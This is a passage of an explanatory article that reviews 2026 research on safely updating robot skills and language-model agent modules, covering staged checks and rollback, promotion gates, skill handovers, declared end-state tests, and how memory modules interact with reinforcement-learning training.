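5. **Activation.** The new version takes over if it meets the thresholds for its setting. One that may run freely in simulation might need a person's approval where people share the workspace.
6. **Monitoring.** The system watches for changes in performance, rule violations and recovery.
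7. **Rollback.** If the results get worse, the system restores the old version and records what happened.

There are four compatibility checks, and version 1.3 would pass the two that most resemble ordinary software tests.

| Check | Question | Grasping skill 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the planner still call the skill in the same way? | Yes |
| Policy | Do the safety rules cover everything the skill may do? | Yes |
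| Behaviour | Are its success, timing, retries, violations and anomalies acceptable compared with the old version's? | No, because anomalies more than triple |
| Recovery | Can the robot still stop safely and return to the old version? | Less reliably than before |

The interface check would also have passed the parcel robot's retrained detector, whose scores kept their format but changed their meaning. The behaviour check could have caught that detector only if someone had measured how often the robot braked for real obstacles. The behaviour check needs recorded runs, so much of its evidence comes from the sandbox and shadow stages.

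The fixed planner makes rollback simpler. Qin and colleagues argue that if the planner and the skills changed at the same time, engineers would find it much harder to locate the cause of a problem or decide what to restore.

### Tests with planted faults

The researchers tested the procedure on a simulated robot arm with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. They wrote six good updates and eight faulty ones for each skill. The initial checks passed all 18 good updates and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. The other six had deliberately mild faults, which the later stages were meant to catch.

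They then compared three ways of handling updates over six rounds, with 15 runs of each. These are the results for the final round.

| | No updates | Install every update | Seven-stage procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated updates that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes with a rule violation or near-violation | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

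The procedure was clearly safer than installing every update, but its advantage over never updating is much less certain. It kept 1.9 of the 7.4 percentage points that unrestricted updating gained, and scores varied too much between runs to show that this smaller gain was real.

In a further test with three levels of strictness, the procedure seems to have rejected between 54% and 64% of the good updates. The paper labels these figures as faulty updates accepted. But it reports that the procedure caught every faulty update in that test, and its explanation refers to good updates that the stricter settings rejected.

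Shadow runs found 40% of the problems that the two trial stages detected, including all the cases in which a skill began to retry erratically. When the researchers disturbed the sensors, objects or motors after activation, rollback restored safe operation only about 80% of the time. This is discouraging because the tests ran in a simulator, which can return the robot to an earlier state instantly.

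The experimental plan called for five runs and eight rounds, but the main results cover 15 runs and six rounds. To estimate how much each stage contributed, the researchers mostly recalculated outcomes from the full system's logs instead of running the system without that stage. The planted faults targeted the same four properties as the checks, so, as the paper acknowledges, the detection rates may not apply to faults that arise by accident in training.

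### A promotion gate for skills that keep learning

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, tested a simpler procedure on skills that were actually learning. A simulated two-armed robot used reinforcement learning to put a peg into a hole. After each round of training, a program called a promotion gate ran the current and new versions of the skill for 30 episodes each. It accepted the new version if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current version's.

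In a second arrangement, the system installed every update but restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The researchers created bad updates by adding random noise to the skills' weights three times in each of four runs.

| | Promotion gate | Rollback only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad updates stopped or reversed, of 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
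| Average drop in reward when a bad update arrived | None | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Updates without added noise that it refused or reversed | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |

The gate's perfect score means little, because the researchers had chosen enough noise to push the reward well below its 10% limit. The refusal rate for other updates, which was zero in two runs but 40% and 50% in the others, is more informative. Some of the refused updates may have been worse, since ordinary training can also do harm, but the experiment did not establish which ones.

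The three bad updates that rollback missed all came in the same run, where the drops were between 6% and 13.4%, below the 15% trigger. Losses of this size can also add up. Suppose each update lowers the reward by 7%. The gate accepts every one, because 7% is below its 10% limit. The rollback rule isn't triggered either, because the reward is never more than 13.5% below the recent median. After five updates, the skill has lost 30% of its original reward. Engineers could prevent this by also comparing each update with a fixed older version.

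The paper openly reports differences between the system's documentation and its code. The gate and the rollback rule ran in a separate experiment program, not in the robot's software, and two of the three advertised learning methods never ran.

The system also had a safety shield, which removed at least 98% of the rule violations on five of six tasks. It did so mostly by cancelling the robot's movements, because there was a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. The robot completed no tasks with the shield on, but it rarely completed any without it either, because most of the skills in this test were untrained. The researchers had at first recorded violations but not completed tasks, so the shield looked almost perfect.

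### Skills that undo each other's work

According to the documentation, the peg robot had four skills: reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. In the code, each "skill" was trained separately on the whole task, always from the standard starting position. During tests, a timer switched control from one skill to the next about every 62 steps. Each skill therefore took over wherever the previous one had left the robot, in a position that might not have been included in its training.

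With equal training, the single learner reached 95% success in its best round, averaged over four runs, while the four skills reached 3.3%. An early comparison favoured the four skills, but they had received ten times as much training as the single learner.

The four skills got the peg into the hole in 269 of 960 episodes, but it was still there at the end in only six of those. The single learner kept the peg in place in 73% of the episodes in which it got that far.

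To test whether the handovers caused the loss, the researchers changed one rule so that the skill in control when the peg entered the hole stayed in control. With no further training, the robot kept the peg in place in 32 of the 56 episodes in which it inserted the peg, compared with 4 of 58 when the clock controlled the handovers. This is good evidence that the switching caused most of the loss, though it comes from a single task. It does not show that dividing a task into real stages would fail, because these skills had never learned separate stages.

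Researchers who study sequences of skills usually give each skill a condition for handing control to the next. Some methods also train each skill to finish in a state from which the next can start. The clock, rather than a handover condition, determined when control passed to the next skill.

Even sensibly divided skills can fail when run in sequence after one of them is updated. For example, a robot's placing skill might have trained only with cups held by the side. If a new grasping skill picks up more cups but holds them by the rim, the placing skill may fail.

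| Invented figures | Old grasping skill | New grasping skill |
|---|---|---|
| Grasps that succeed | 95% | 98% |
| Placements that succeed after a good grasp | 95% | 60% |
| Cups picked up and placed correctly | 90% | 59% |

The new grasping skill does better than the old one when tested alone, and the placing skill is unchanged. But a test of grasping followed by placing would show that the two don't work well together.

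### Declaring and checking end states

Engineers can make such failures visible by stating what each skill must achieve before the next one begins. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, built a robot system around this idea. An agent that runs on the language model GPT-6 Astra watches a few demonstrations and turns them into "Skill Blocks". Each block records:

- the change it should bring about
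- the situations in which it applies
- a general strategy
- a way to find the relevant objects in the current scene
- the controllers that can carry it out
- a test of the result, which can return pass, fail or inconclusive
- what to do if it fails

Each block relies on the result of the previous one, not on the method that produced it, so engineers can replace the grasp detector inside a block and retest that block without changing the others.

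In the cup example, the grasping block might guarantee that "the cup is upright and held by the side". A grasp by the rim would fail this test before the robot tried to place the cup. If the guarantee were only "the robot is holding the cup", the same grasp would pass and the placement would still fail. So the method depends on a person or the agent knowing which details the next skill needs. If the guarantee leaves one out, the next skill becomes what Sculley and colleagues called an undeclared consumer.

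In tests, the checks changed what the robot did. In one, the agent picked up a bowl but lacked enough evidence that the bowl was ready to be placed, so it replanned the remaining steps and completed the task. In another, two blocks learned from three demonstrations solved all three test cases. Outside the situations they had learned, the robot stopped at the first missing result. Adding two learned blocks to a library of six raised successes on related tasks from none to four out of six.

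The full system succeeded in 99.9% of simulated tasks on the LIBERO benchmark. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angles, lighting, layout and other conditions, it scored 92.4%, ahead of the next best system's 89.7%. The compared systems use different models and tools, so these scores do not show how much the result checks contributed.

Checks on physical results can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other machines, reports a comparison of 13 detectors that use vision-language models to judge whether a robot's action succeeded. The best detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

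Suppose a detector correctly identifies 77% of successful steps and 77% of failed ones, and its errors are independent. If a robot completes five steps correctly, the detector will wrongly report at least one failure 73% of the time. It will also miss 23% of real failures. A direct measurement, such as whether the gripper has closed without catching anything, may be more reliable for some steps.

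The success condition can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes in which about a quarter involved a condition that was missing from the instructions or contradicted them. A robot that follows its instructions correctly can fail such a check, and an update that teaches it to pass may make it worse at doing what its user wanted.

### A trained model inside hand-written code

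Agents built on language models have a similar problem at the boundary between the model and the hand-written modules around it. These modules select which memories go into the model's input, supply instructions for reasoning, and convert its answers into actions. If the model has learned to work with one form of input, a new memory module that supplies a different form can make its answers worse, even when the stored information is useful.

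Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, built a framework for measuring such effects. It gives perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action modules fixed input and output formats, so that researchers can exchange one and keep the others. (Reflection means that the model reviews its decision before acting.) They tested combinations in four simulated environments:

- DeliveryBench, in which the agent works as a courier in a city and tries to maximize its hourly profit
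- ALFRED, in which it does household chores
- MiniGrid, in which it moves around a simple grid and handles objects
- RoboTHOR, in which it searches realistic rooms for an object

The benefit of a memory module depended on the reasoning module that used it. In tests of GPT-5 mini on DeliveryBench, the researchers replaced a basic memory with MemoryBank, which stores past events, summaries and general lessons. This raised hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 with ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning and action. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the model used plain step-by-step reasoning.

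The agents also undid their own work, as the peg robot had. In one ALFRED task, an agent put a pillow in the right place, then mistook it for the next pillow it had to move, so it kept picking up the same pillow and putting it down.

The researchers next trained a small language model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on DeliveryBench. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt a task several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the group's average. The reward was the change in the agent's earnings. A second method, SUPO, used the same environment and reward but had the model summarize its history every eight actions and base its later decisions on the summary.

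After training, they attached different modules to the model without training it further. The table shows hourly profit. "Debate" means several copies of the model discuss each decision. The last three rows use richer memory modules.

| Modules around the model | No reinforcement learning | GRPO | SUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic memory only | −3.07 | 5.80 | 5.48 |
| Debate, basic memory | −3.20 | 7.87 | 6.56 |
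| ReAct, basic memory | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| ReAct, OpenClaw | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |
| ReAct, MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| ReAct, DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |

GRPO raised the score in every row, by 8.87 with basic memory only, 1.13 with MemoryBank and 1.43 with OpenClaw. The table gives no error ranges, so the two smaller gains could be due to chance. Training the bare model therefore did not reliably improve the fuller agents.

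Training also changed which modules were worth having. Before training, MemoryBank and OpenClaw each improved the ReAct agent by about 3. After GRPO training, the agent did worse with any of the three richer memories than with basic memory, by 0.60 to 1.59. A team that chose MemoryBank for the untrained model would have needed to reconsider after training.

With SUPO, all three richer memories helped again, by 0.74 to 2.44. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use condensed history, which resembles what these memories provide. This is plausible and fits the fact that SUPO did no better than GRPO with basic memory only. But they tested only one small model in one environment, and did not separately vary the form of the summaries.

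### What rollback cannot undo

Rolling back an update to a robot's skill or a language model restores the old software but does not undo what the new version did. If a new grasping skill breaks a glass, reloading the old skill will not repair it. The old skill may also have to take over from a position it never met in training, much like the peg robot's skills after each handover. A real robot may first have to move its arm to a safe position while still touching something, a problem the simulated tests avoided. If the surroundings have changed since the old version last ran, it may no longer work as well as its record suggests.

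Even the software may not return completely to its earlier state. When the peg experiment restored a skill's old weights, it did not restore the record of the skill's best past reward, so the skill's performance could still be compared with that of a discarded version. The problem is larger for an agent with a memory, because notes written by the faulty model can remain and mislead the restored one. Engineers need to save the memory, thresholds and settings along with the weights.

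Rollback also starts only when a monitor detects a problem. A monitor that measured only speed and success would have recorded grasping skill 1.3 as an improvement. Similarly, the shield that paralysed the robot passed its test because the test did not measure the problem.

Making two updates at once can cause a different problem, because updates that help separately may do harm together. Suppose a new grasping skill alone would raise a robot's success rate from 80% to 83%, and a new placing skill alone would raise it to 84%, but together they would lower it to 60%. Restoring either old skill would bring the rate back above 80%, so neither update is faulty by itself. To discover this, engineers have to test all four combinations of old and new skills, and the number of combinations grows to 1,024 with ten updates.

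Installing one update at a time avoids most of this work but slows improvement. Even then, a drop in performance after an update may be due to chance or a change in the surroundings. Engineers can test whether the update caused the drop by restoring the old version, checking whether performance recovers, and then retrying the new version where a failure would do no harm.

### Whether to train the parts together

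Chen and colleagues recommend training the language model together with the modules it will use, but they did not test this. SUPO is only a step in that direction, because it trained the model to work with summaries, not with the memory modules themselves.

Joint training would probably help at first. With a single reward, a grasping skill could learn to hold cups in a way that suits the placing skill, which it cannot learn from separate rewards. The single learner's 95% success at the peg task also shows that undivided training can work well, although the four skills it beat shared control in a particularly poor way.

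The GRPO-trained model had adapted to the basic input it received in training and did worse with memories that had helped before. A model trained jointly with MemoryBank might depend just as heavily on MemoryBank's format, and replacing that module could then require retraining the whole agent.

Nie and colleagues call this kind of burden the "retraining tax". When many abilities share the same weights, correcting one of them requires new data, another round of training and a check of everything that worked before. Their system avoids training, so they have a reason to stress this burden, but old abilities do need rechecking. Their system still relies on a large pretrained model, and when the supplier replaces that model, every block that depends on its output will need retesting.

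A team could reduce the dependence by training the model with several memory modules in turn and keeping another aside for testing. There is some reason to expect this to work, since SUPO's benefits extended to three memory modules not used in its training. To measure the effects of later replacement, researchers could train one agent's parts together and another's one at a time, then install the same new memory in both and compare how much performance each agent lost and how much retraining it needed to recover.

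Joint training would also change how engineers manage versions. Because the parts adapt to one another, engineers would need to check, activate and roll them back together. They would no longer have to decide which part to restore, but one bad change can force them to give up every good change released with it.
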